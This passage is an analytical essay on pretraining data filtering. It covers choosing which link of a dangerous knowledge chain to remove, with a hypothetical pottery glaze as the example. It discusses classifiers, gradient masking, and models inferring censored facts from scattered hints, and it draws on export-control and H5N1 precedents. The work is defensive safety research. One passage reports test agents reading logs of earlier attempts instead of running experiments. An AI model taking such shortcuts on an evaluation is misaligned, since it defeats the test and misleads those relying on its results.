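Larger models need fewer repetitions to learn something, at least when the amount of training text stays the same. Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model memorised texts from fewer copies than their 1-billion-parameter model did. Christoph and colleagues found that larger models improved mainly on rarer facts, since small models were about as good on common ones.

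Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, suggest that this happens because a model has limited capacity, and training uses it for whatever most reduces errors in predicting the text. Storing a rare fact reduces those errors very little, so a small model may learn almost nothing from a rare source while there are still common patterns to learn. In one mixture of web text and invented biographies, a model with 410 million parameters could recall almost nothing after each biography had appeared about 200 times. A model with 70 million parameters failed to recall the biographies after about 3,000 appearances of each.

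Models do not learn facts that appear below a certain frequency in their training data. Gu and colleagues found that this threshold falls as models grow, in proportion to 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer.

That threshold is a share of the training text, however, and developers often train larger models on more text. If both the model and the text are ten times larger, the necessary share falls by a factor of 14, but a given share represents ten times as many mentions, so the number of mentions needed falls by only about 30%. This is a rough extrapolation from small models, though it fits Wei and colleagues' finding that the same number of copies leaves a weaker trace in a larger body of text.

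Larger released models show the same advantage. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. The median paper that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. On their fitted curve, making a model ten times larger improves recall as much as having more than a thousand times as many papers on the topic. They could not see any model's training data, so the number of papers is only an indirect measure of how often a topic appears in it.

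A developer can't therefore test a small model, find that it learns nothing from two documents, and assume the same of its largest one.

### Finding 30 documents in a billion

The main objection is that the developer has to find the documents before it can remove them. If the training data contains a billion documents and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of those that don't mention the additive, the filter will remove about a million unrelated documents to catch 30 relevant ones.

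A million documents is only 0.1% of the data, far less than the keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* removed. But a classifier for the additive will mostly flag text about other additives and other glazes by mistake, so the million could include most of what the model would have read about glazes. The developer would then have removed much of the subject when they meant to remove one link.

Choosing the rarer link also no longer saves much text. With the same false-positive rate, removing the purification would take out the same million innocent documents plus its own 6,000. Removing the additive instead saves 5,970 documents, about 0.6% of the total removed. The false-positive rate would have to be about 3 in 100 million to remove no more than 30 innocent documents.

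Thirty examples are also very few for training and testing a classifier. If the developer holds out ten for testing and the classifier catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The count of 30 came from a search that may have missed other documents.

Existing classifiers make many mistakes even on broad subjects with plenty of examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier for hazardous biology had 44% precision at 98% recall, meaning it caught nearly all the target text, but more than half of what it flagged was something else.

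### Cheaper ways to search

The best reply to the objection is probably that the developer can use a simple text search instead of running a classifier on every document. Rare things often have unusual names, and if the additive has one, the search will find most of the relevant documents and almost nothing else.

Keyword lists can miss relevant text and flag irrelevant text, though. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a search for cybersecurity text using 795 keywords. The list was in English, so it missed text in other languages, and 17 of the keywords were so general that they caused many false positives. A list broad enough to catch nearly everything can also flag a large share of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a list meant to remove nearly all discussion of AI from a training set. It flagged 9.30% of the pre-training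 data, and the paper calls this approach probably unsuitable for production.

A developer could also block particular sources. The data pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) checks each page's web domain against a blocklist and rejects matches before analysing any content. The pipeline is for general cleaning, but the same method would work well if 25 of the 30 documents came from one potters' newsletter. It would also remove the rest of the newsletter, and it would miss copies on other websites.

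A two-stage filter, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would avoid most of the false positives. Suppose a search for every known name of the additive finds 10,000 documents, including 29 of the 30. If the classifier then wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it removes ten harmless documents instead of a million. Its error rate will probably be higher on these harder cases, but even a 5% rate would remove only about 500. One person could also read all 10,000 in about four weeks of work, at a minute each.

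With the second stage added, the filter removes a document only if both stages flag it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their two-stage filter made fewer false positives than the keyword list alone but missed more of the target text. The list alone removed more biothreat proxy knowledge, while lowering average scores on general-knowledge tests by less than one percentage point. Their minimum of two blocked terms per document is reasonable for filtering a whole subject, but a document that names the additive once would never reach the classifier.

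These methods make a link easy to remove if it is distinctive. If the potters' additive is ordinary wood ash, a keyword search will return millions of documents about fireplaces and gardens, and the developer will have to rely on the classifier again. A common link with a technical name could well be easier to remove than a rare one that people describe in everyday words. Using token-level filtering to remove single sentences would reduce the damage from each false positive but wouldn't make the right sentences easier to find.

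### Whether the model had learned the link anyway

If models learn very little from a few documents, which is the premise for removing the rarest link, perhaps the developer had no reason to remove the original 30.

Suppose a model learns a link once it has read T documents about it. A filter with a 5% miss rate divides the number of documents by 20, so it changes whether the model learns the link only if the original number was between T and 20 times T. For the additive, that means T must be between 1.5 and 30. If the model needs 50 documents, it would not have learned about the additive even without the filter, and if it needs only one, it will probably learn about it from the documents the filter misses.

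Filtering the purification makes a difference only if the threshold T is between 300 and 6,000 documents. But if T is that high, the model would not have learned the additive from its 30 documents, and the chain would be broken without any filter. Removing the additive is therefore either useful or unnecessary in most of these cases, and when it is unnecessary, the developer loses only 30 documents. Real learning is more gradual than this, but the developer doesn't know T, so a precaution that removes so little data makes sense. The developer should not claim that the filter made the model safe without comparing the model with an unfiltered one.

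Removing the rarest link is unnecessary if the model would not have learned it anyway. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that small models can miss rare facts entirely, but this seems less likely for the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models had stored facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages in its sample almost as often as facts from the most-viewed fifth, but recalled them less reliably. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), the three strongest models failed to recall any verified answer to only 2.19–2.65% of questions about obscure facts.

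A model that answers a direct question wrongly may therefore still contain the fact, and a better prompt or more reasoning may bring it out. But a little-read Wikipedia page may have many more copies and mentions than the additive. Smith and colleagues tested a case closer to 30 documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model they tested, scored 0.90 out of 1 for its references on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 papers in the index they used. The lower score is poor, but too high for a developer to assume that the model knows nothing about such a topic.

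### Training that tolerates missed documents

An ordinary filter has no effect on a document it misses. Shilov and colleagues tried to address this with selective gradient masking (SGTM), published in December 2025. The developer keeps the dangerous text in the training data, has the model learn from it in a small set of parameters, and then deletes what those parameters contain.

Before training, the developer reserves some parameters in each layer for the unwanted knowledge. When a document is labelled dangerous, training updates only the reserved parameters. When a document is confidently labelled safe, training switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled documents can update all parameters. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

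The method is useful because it also captures dangerous documents' effects when the labels missed them. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise in the dangerous subject, they store most of what the model learns from these unlabelled documents. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly different texts changed each group of parameters. Text on the dangerous subject mainly changed the reserved ones, even when it was unlabelled.

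The researchers first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The model had 64 million parameters, with about 3% of the components in each layer reserved, and the researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish without labels. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as a normally trained model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model.

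An ordinary filter with the same misses would have let all 144 million tokens through. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed almost as much as a perfect filter, though the model was slightly worse at English than one trained with the imperfect filter. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Their second test used real labelling mistakes. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's topic classifier for the labels. Articles about medicine or chemistry also contain biology, so removing only the biology articles leaves some of it in the training data. At any given level of general knowledge, the model trained with SGTM was worse at predicting biology text than models trained with that filter or with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles.

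The removal was also hard to reverse. Restoring the model's performance on biology took 92 million tokens of biology text in fine-tuning, the same as after the stricter filter, compared with 13 million after RMU, a standard unlearning method. SGTM made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues also expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

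For the glaze, SGTM could make rarity less important. The 64-million-parameter model leaked between 0.5% and 2% of the missed text when up to 40% of the text targeted for removal was unlabelled. If the same rates applied to the purification, its 300 missed documents would teach the model about as much as 1.5 to 6 documents normally would, which is close to the number of documents on the additive that an ordinary filter misses.

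It is much less clear that SGTM would help with the additive itself. The reserved parameters need labelled text to specialise, and in the Spanish test they had hundreds of millions of tokens of it. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia text, and Shilov and colleagues say a dangerous subject would probably make up a smaller share in practice. The additive has only about 28 labelled documents, which may not be enough for the reserved parameters to absorb what the model learns from the one or two unlabelled ones.

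The experiments also did not test dangerous capabilities, because the models were too small for the usual tests to be very informative. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later reported using gradient routing, the wider family of methods, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the aim was to remove unwanted behaviour from models that had already been pre-trained. No one has yet tested whether the method can absorb a few missed documents about one rare fact while a large model is first learning that fact.

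## The case for removing the link that is hardest to infer

Suppose the developer finds and removes all 30 documents on the additive. The training data still includes a survey of ten materials that give a glaze the same colour, and a kiln manual showing that nine of them burn off below the guild's firing temperature. The model can still infer by elimination which material the guild uses, so the developer has lost 30 documents for no benefit.

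To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the survey, the manual and anything else that leads to the same answer. Removing only the 30 documents would be like what Wu and colleagues call superficial unlearning, and DUMIC's search for supporting facts is one way to find what else to remove. Suppose 5,000 other documents contain adjacent facts about the additive and none contain adjacent facts about the firing schedule. Properly removing the additive would then take out 5,030 documents, while removing the firing schedule would take out 400. Removing a link that is hard to infer can therefore take out fewer documents in total, even when more documents mention that link.

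Removing several links doesn't make up for choosing ones that are easy to infer. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of inferring the mineral if that link is removed, 90% for the purification, 70% for the additive and 5% for the firing schedule. If the developer removes the first three and the chances are independent, the model has a 38% chance of completing the chain. Removing only the firing schedule lowers that to 5%. The 38% is probably too high, since removing one link may also remove evidence for another, but it would have to fall below 5% to change the choice.

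### Logic, patterns and measurement

Some links follow logically from the remaining facts, so they must be true if those facts are. Examples include links inferred by elimination and the sibling relationships in Wang and colleagues' Harry Potter data.

A model can only guess other links from a pattern. If glazes with 10%, 20% and 40% of the mineral mature at 1,200, 1,160 and 1,080 degrees, a model that has read all three figures can guess that a glaze with 30% matures at about 1,120 degrees. The guess could be wrong, because the 30% glaze may not lie on the same line.

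Some links have to be measured or found by trial. If the guild's additive makes the glaze melt 150 degrees below the trend for similar mixtures, and nobody outside the guild has fired that mixture, reading will not reveal the right temperature. The hardest link to infer is therefore a measured result that similar cases would lead you to get wrong, while one that fits the trend is much easier to infer.

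A pattern can save a potter a lot of work even when it doesn't give the exact answer. Suppose the temperature could be anything from 900 to 1,300 degrees in steps of 10, and the firing could last any whole number of hours from one to ten. That makes 410 combinations, and a potter trying them in random order would need about 206 firings on average. If the model narrows the temperature to a range of 100 degrees, 110 combinations are left and the average falls to about 56. At one firing a week, she would finish in about a year instead of four.

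In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) divides reasoning differently, into induction (finding patterns), deduction, and abduction (coming up with a new hypothesis to explain something). He argues that generative AI has mastered induction, is quickly getting better at deduction, and lacks a mechanism for abduction. If so, a removed link that requires a new idea might be fairly hard for a model to infer. But a missing link in a recipe is often an ordinary material or number, and the model only has to pick the right one.

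### Working out a hidden city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran what appears to be the first direct test of whether a model can recover a censored fact from hints scattered across its training data. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. The examples gave the city's distance or direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, but none identified the city behind the code name.

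When the researchers asked for the name of the hidden city, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. They could also use the city's identity to choose a food commonly eaten there, giving the right one a 57% probability on average when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries. The models did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again.

Three exact distances are enough to find a city on a globe, so the models had plenty of evidence. What makes the result worrying for a filter is that they combined evidence from many separate documents when their only training task was to predict distances and directions. The other four tasks had more mixed results:

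| Task | What the model trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of biased coins | Favoured the right bias, but with low accuracy overall |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions | Could define most of them, but struggled with the more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions | Identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly |
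| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Gave the right hidden values an average probability of 80% |

The coin task shows that a model can combine a lot of weak evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. From the probabilities a model gave, the researchers could tell which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4.

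Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, again without written reasoning, and the models did worse than after fine-tuning. The researchers take this as a sign that the models work out the hidden fact during training rather than when asked about it. If so, a developer who reads a model's answers and written reasoning may see no trace of the inference.

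The experiment made the inference easier than it would be in practice, because each dataset consisted of thousands of examples about a few hidden facts, whereas pre-training text is full of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety. They also noted that the variety of pre-training text could help a model as well as hinder it.

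The code names may also have helped, because they showed which examples belonged together. The models did poorly on the mixture task, which had no code names. This is a reason to be careful with a filter that replaces only the additive's name with a blank marker, because the marker then works as a code name and the model can connect all the remaining information about the additive. Removing the whole passage would avoid this.

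Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found that models were less reliable at using facts from their training to explain examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots: one always replied in German, one gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and one used words beginning with vowels. They then showed the model sample replies from a chatbot and asked it to name the chatbot and describe its behaviour. The model could name the German-speaking chatbot but struggled to name the other two, and seeing the vowel chatbot's replies made it less likely to give the right name. It was better at describing the chatbots' behaviour than at naming them.

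### Joining facts from memory

A model may be unable to infer a link that follows logically from what it knows, because it has to combine the right facts. In an October 2026 study, Detkov and colleagues measured how quickly combining facts gets harder as the number of facts grows. They used chains of real facts that the models knew individually. For example, working out the birth year of the director of *Jaws* takes two facts.

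| Facts to join | Accuracy with the facts in the prompt | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 81% (Kimi) | 12% or less |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

The ranges cover the large open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. The researchers gave every person and thing in the prompt an invented name so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and added 16 decoy chains so that the models had to follow the right one. All three models still joined three facts at least 94% of the time.

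A developer could roughly measure how hard a missing link is to infer by counting the remembered facts the model has to join to reach it. By this measure, a link that takes four facts is fairly safe, and the developer could raise the count by removing the nearest adjacent facts. But the link is only this safe when the model has to answer at once.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause by training a small model from scratch on artificial facts. Suppose the model has learned that Ada invented the glaze and that Ada's favourite additive is ash. To name the favourite additive of the glaze's inventor, it has to identify Ada and then retrieve her favourite additive. The model learned to do this if the second fact had served as the second step of some other combination in training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model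 never learned to combine it, however long the training lasted.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the order of the layers, the stages through which a model processes text. The lower layers correctly find Ada. But to learn a single fact, the upper layers only have to output an answer the lower layers have already found, so they don't learn to start from Ada and look up something about her. When the researchers ran the text through the same layers twice, so that the second pass could use the lookup abilities from the first, the model did much better on the combinations that had failed.

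It isn't clear how well this remedy works. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as developers do with language models, instead of only the final answer. Neither a standard model nor a looped model, which used its layers twice, correctly answered more than 1.2% of two-step questions whose middle entity had never linked two facts in training. They think a looped model needs many more examples that combine facts, for each fact, than theirs received.

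They then designed a model that feeds the middle entity into its second pass as if it were a word in the text. When they trained it only on final answers, two of the three versions answered these questions almost perfectly. When they trained it on every token, the best version reached 78% on average and then got worse as training continued. The models were tiny and trained on invented facts, but the results suggest that the limit depends partly on a model's design, so a developer should not assume that it will apply to models designed differently.

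### When the model can reason in writing

All these tests of joining facts from memory required an immediate answer, but people often let current models write out their reasoning first. A model that does so can answer the *Jaws* question by first writing down the director's name. It then has to recall only one more fact, instead of making both lookups in a single pass through its layers.

Detkov and colleagues did not test whether models join facts from memory better when they write down each fact as it comes up, but their results give some idea of how much it could help. The models knew every individual fact and could nearly always join two or three facts that were in the prompt. Writing facts down makes joining them from memory much more like joining facts in the prompt. If each step worked 95% of the time, a model could join four facts 81% of the time, compared with at most 12% from memory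 without writing.

The model also has to think of the right facts. The question about *Jaws* makes it clear what to look up first, but a question about the guild's additive doesn't mention the survey of colouring materials or the kiln manual. If 20 facts look relevant at each of three steps, there are 8,000 possible paths, and most of them don't reach the answer. Written reasoning lets a model try a path, reject it and try another, but that takes longer as the number of steps grows.

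It is safer to assume that a model that reasons in writing can work out any link that follows from two or three facts it still knows. Removing only that link would protect very little.

### Asking a model to rediscover what it has lost

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed testing directly whether a model can re-derive a result it has unlearned. The tester makes the model unlearn a known result, such as a theorem, along with everything that leads to it. The tester then gives the model some basic axioms and tools and asks it to derive the result again. A proof assistant can check the proof of a theorem, and hidden test cases can check an algorithm.

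Yang calls the material to be removed the "forget-closure" of the result. It includes paraphrases, intermediate results and longer chains of reasoning that lead to the same result. He wanted to find out whether AI can make scientific discoveries, so he would count a successful derivation as evidence that it can, but for a developer choosing a link to filter, it would mean that the filter had failed.

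It is hard to decide where the forget-closure should end. The axioms imply the theorem, so removing everything that implies it would leave the model nothing to derive it from. The tester has to remove the short derivations and leave the long ones. The test then measures how long a derivation the model can manage, and the result depends on the cutoff the tester chose.

Yang's paper contains no experiment, but Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 well-known algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network, and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained the model to stop revealing it, then gave the model programming problems with a time limit based on that algorithm's efficiency. The model could run code, and after a failed attempt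 the same model acted as a reviewer and suggested what had gone wrong.

The table gives the average percentage of successful attempts:

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model without hints. These included all six that a programming website rated as hardest, but only one of the 12 that it rated as easier.

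The two Qwen models are the same size, but the one trained to reason at length succeeded more than four times as often without hints. The models may differ in other ways, so written reasoning might not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the argument that testing a model without written reasoning understates what it can infer.

Zhao and colleagues removed only the target algorithm and left the supporting knowledge in place, which makes their test less strict than Yang's but closer to filtering a single link. The main problem is that unlearning leaves traces. The models still revealed something about the algorithm in 4–10% of test questions, so in some of the successful cases they may have remembered it instead of inventing it. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models could invent.

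Unlearning can also make a model look worse at inference than it is. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to an average of 68% after unlearning, a drop that a model that had never read about the algorithm would not have suffered. Detailed hints restored much of the models' performance, so they could still program, but coming up with an idea may require abilities that following instructions does not.

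In a separate test, the researchers blocked the models from writing words in the algorithm's name, without any unlearning. Success fell by an average of 23 percentage points across four models that reason at length. The models seem to use the name to recall the method, so removing a distinctive name could hinder a model even when it still has the adjacent facts. But this protection is weak, since the models often found the method anyway.

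Programming is also an unusually good setting for rediscovery, because a model can run its code to check whether it works. A model can suggest additives for pottery, but a person has to fire the pots to test them.

A cleaner test would use a model that had never read the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1930. Researchers could ask such a model about a discovery made in 1935 and see whether it can work out the answer from what was known before. Talkie's developers avoided using modern AI models to read the scanned pages because such models can insert modern facts into old text.

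*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that a correct answer about an event after a model's training cutoff may come from leaked text, and that even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a modern account of it. These models also lack everything else people learned after the cutoff, so they have far fewer adjacent facts than a modern model with one link removed. The modern model might therefore make a discovery that these models miss.

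*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, avoids retraining by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms. This makes recall harder, but the model may still have memorized the answer, so solving a puzzle would not show that it could infer a link that a filter had removed.

### A secret assembled from open sources

People can also assemble restricted information from public pieces. In 1979 the US government asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland said he had written it from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that it could restrict even public information if someone had combined it in a way that endangered national security.

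Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, after concluding that the article contained important concepts he could not find in public sources. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in its November issue.

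The case therefore ended without a higher court deciding whether a collection of public facts can be secret. It also doesn't show how much Morland inferred and how much people told him in interviews. It is still a useful precedent for filtering because the government was worried about the combination as well as the separate facts. The published filters that score documents score them one at a time, so if every page is harmless by itself, they will keep all of them and the model can learn from the whole collection.

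### What stronger models change

How hard a link is to infer depends on the model. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both, although the two models may also have differed in design and in how OpenAI fine-tuned them. If a developer finds that this year's model can't work out the additive, that is only weak evidence that next year's model can't.

This matters less for a particular open-weight model, whose parameters stay the same after release. But users can give it more time to reason or connect it to tools that check its guesses. A developer should therefore test every new model with ample reasoning time and tools before release, even if the filter hasn't changed.

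Using a stronger model for the test is difficult. The developer would ideally give the strongest available model all the adjacent facts and ask for the additive, but that model may have been trained on the original 30 documents. Telling it to ignore what it knows is not enough, because *Time Machine Experiments* notes that prompting a current model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove later knowledge. The developer would have to train a large filtered model or build a similar puzzle from invented facts, as Treutlein and colleagues did with their code names.

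Removing a link from training data will probably stop working first for links that can be deduced logically. If models keep getting better at formal proof as quickly as Zahavy describes, a developer can't count on a long derivation to keep a link hidden.

Progress in formal proof matters much less for facts that somebody has to measure. A theorem already follows from its axioms, and a model can check a proof by computation alone. But the training data might not determine the temperature at which the guild's glaze melts. If two temperatures fit the data equally well, even a perfect reasoner would have to guess between them.

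Removing a measured link could still protect less against stronger models. They may find patterns that weaker models miss, which leaves the potter with fewer firings to try. They may also simulate the glaze, if people understand its chemistry well enough, or plan the test firings so that each one rules out more possibilities. Removing a link protects longest when similar cases are misleading, no good simulation exists and each trial is slow or expensive.

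ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests AI agents on this kind of problem by asking them to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts, and they sometimes tried to read those instead of running new experiments to work out the rules. Similarly, a model with a search tool could look up the glaze's firing schedule if it were on a museum's website, however hard it would have been to infer.

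## The case for removing the link that is hardest to find in public

The argument for this choice is that a model adds danger only where it supplies something its user could not easily get elsewhere, so the developer should remove the link that a search is least likely to turn up. If a museum's website gives the guild's firing schedule, for example, the developer would have to remove 400 documents to filter the schedule out of the training data, and a potter could still find it with one search.

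Suppose a potter with only a search engine has a 95% chance of finding the mineral, 90% for the purification, 80% for the additive and 10% for the firing schedule. Her chance of finding all four is about 7%. An unfiltered model gives her each link 95% of the time, which raises her overall chance to 81%. If the developer removes a link, she has to search for it instead:

| Link removed from the model | Her chance of getting all four links |
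|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| The mineral | 81% |
| The purification | 77% |
| The additive | 69% |
| The firing schedule | 9% |

Removing the firing schedule takes away nearly all the help the model gave, while removing the mineral achieves nothing, because the search engine was already as good as the model at finding it. If a chain has two hard-to-find links, though, the filter needs to cover both. If search also found the additive only 10% of the time, search alone would complete the chain less than 1% of the time, and a model that lacked only the schedule would still raise that about tenfold.

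Developers already use search as a baseline when they test finished models. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes companies checking whether their models help people with virology tasks more than existing tools such as the internet. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, argues that much of the scientific information a chatbot offers is already widely available elsewhere.

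Early comparisons of people working with and without a language model found little difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two of them. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement over the internet. An exercise by the think tank RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Both tested models that are now far behind the best ones.

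### Foreign availability

Export controls rest on similar reasoning. A government that stops a company from selling a machine abroad achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one from another country. *Finding Common Ground* (National Academies, 1991) traces this idea to the years after the Second World War, when the United States and its allies set up COCOM, a committee to coordinate their embargoes. It also describes a 1988 amendment that barred the US government from keeping a unilateral national security control unless it found that the item had no foreign source.

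US regulations call this "foreign availability". The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, which is Part 768 of the Commerce Department's export rules. An item has to meet four criteria, and each has a rough equivalent for a link that a developer might filter:

| Criterion | In export control | For a link |
|---|---|---|
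| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | The user can actually reach the link |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | The developer doesn't control the source |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the control ineffective | One copy |
| Comparable quality | The item is alike in function, performance and service life | The source is accurate and complete enough to use |

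Under the quality criterion, a hobbyist's page that gets two of the firing temperatures wrong is no substitute for the real schedule, even if it is the first search result. Another company's model could be a substitute, since the developer doesn't control that either. If a popular open-weight model already gives the schedule correctly, anyone who can run it has access to the link.

A company that wants a control lifted has to submit evidence that the item is available abroad, such as foreign catalogues, trade articles or photographs. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that it is, the government normally lifts the control or grants the licence. The President can override this for national security, but then has to pursue negotiations to end the foreign supply.

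Part 768 implements a 1979 law that Congress largely repealed in 2018 and replaced with the Export Control Reform Act. The new act keeps the idea in a weaker form. In it, Congress declared that controls by one country on widely available items "generally are less effective" and told the government to set up a process for assessing comparable foreign items.

The U.S. Code requires officials to consider how emerging technologies are developing in foreign countries, how controls would affect their development in the United States, and how well controls would limit their spread. A developer could ask similar questions about a link: who else already supplies it, how much useful knowledge the model would lose, and whether removing it would hinder anyone. The statute does not make foreign availability decisive, and a developer need not treat public availability as decisive either. A link that is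 somewhat easier to find may be the better one to remove if that means losing much less useful text.

### Machines for making chips

Current US controls on chip-making equipment depend heavily on other suppliers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, American companies already face restrictions on selling and servicing such equipment for Chinese factories, but their Dutch and Japanese competitors often do not, so Chinese manufacturers buy from them instead. The foundation wants tighter controls and argues that they could work because China cannot yet make the most advanced machines itself.

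Under the licensing rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign-made item performs the same function. A substitute therefore strengthens the exporter's argument but doesn't guarantee a licence.

Congress has considered going further with the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied countries' controls into line. Baumgartner (2026) proposed a version in June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would have officials identify "chokepoint" equipment and develop a way to establish that no country of concern, such as China, makes comparable equipment in high volume. The United States would then ask its allies to adopt the same controls. If they had not done so within 240 days, it would extend its own controls to their exports, though it could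 delay this once by up to 60 days.

Under the proposal, the machine is not a chokepoint if China makes a substitute, but a substitute sold by an ally is a reason to negotiate. The same distinction applies to the glaze. If five companies train models on one archive that contains the firing schedule, a single company achieves little by removing it, but all five could agree to remove it. No agreement among developers would help if the schedule were on the museum's website.

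Closing off every supplier can also be expensive. According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, cutting Chinese memory-chip makers off from Dutch equipment would raise prices for devices and servers while memory is already short.

### In the training data but not in the search results

A filter can only remove a link that is in the training data. Most training text comes from the web, but there are at least four ways a link in the data might still be hard to find.

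The developer may have paid for the text. Publishers license archives of journals and books to AI companies, and a potter without a subscription can't read them. A model that learned the firing schedule from an old trade journal gives her information that was behind a paywall.

Developers use copies of the web that go back years, so their data may include pages that are no longer online. A potter who posted the schedule on her website in 2014 may have taken it down in 2019. Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers use, might still hold a copy, but its index lists pages by address, so a person who doesn't know the address can't simply search the archive for words about glazes.

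The text may be in a language the user doesn't read. Someone who searches in English probably won't find a Portuguese kiln manual, but a model trained on both languages may be able to answer her in English.

Finally, the information may be scattered. One forum post might give the temperatures and another the times, with both ranked below several hundred pages of advertisements in search results. A model trains on all the text in its dataset, including pages that people rarely open.

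A developer can judge how hard a link is to find better from where its documents came from than from how many there are, because one copy on a museum's front page is enough to make a link easy to find. If the developer's records show that all 400 documents on the firing schedule came from a single licensed archive, that suggests the schedule is hard to find. The schedule is also easier to remove, because the developer can search one archive instead of a billion web pages. The developer needs good records of its sources both to make this judgment and to narrow the search.

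### The bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012, the US government tried to keep one link out of the scientific literature. Two research groups had studied how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*.

In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed and planned a way to share those details with people who had a legitimate need.

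Restricting access to the details proved difficult because health officials and scientists in many countries had a claim to see them, and each additional recipient would make them less secret. In February 2012, a group made up in large part of flu researchers met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

At the end of March, the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full. The board said the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited new evidence that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and said cooperation against pandemics depended on sharing information freely. Both papers came out later that year, after the Dutch government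 made Fouchier apply for an export licence for his.

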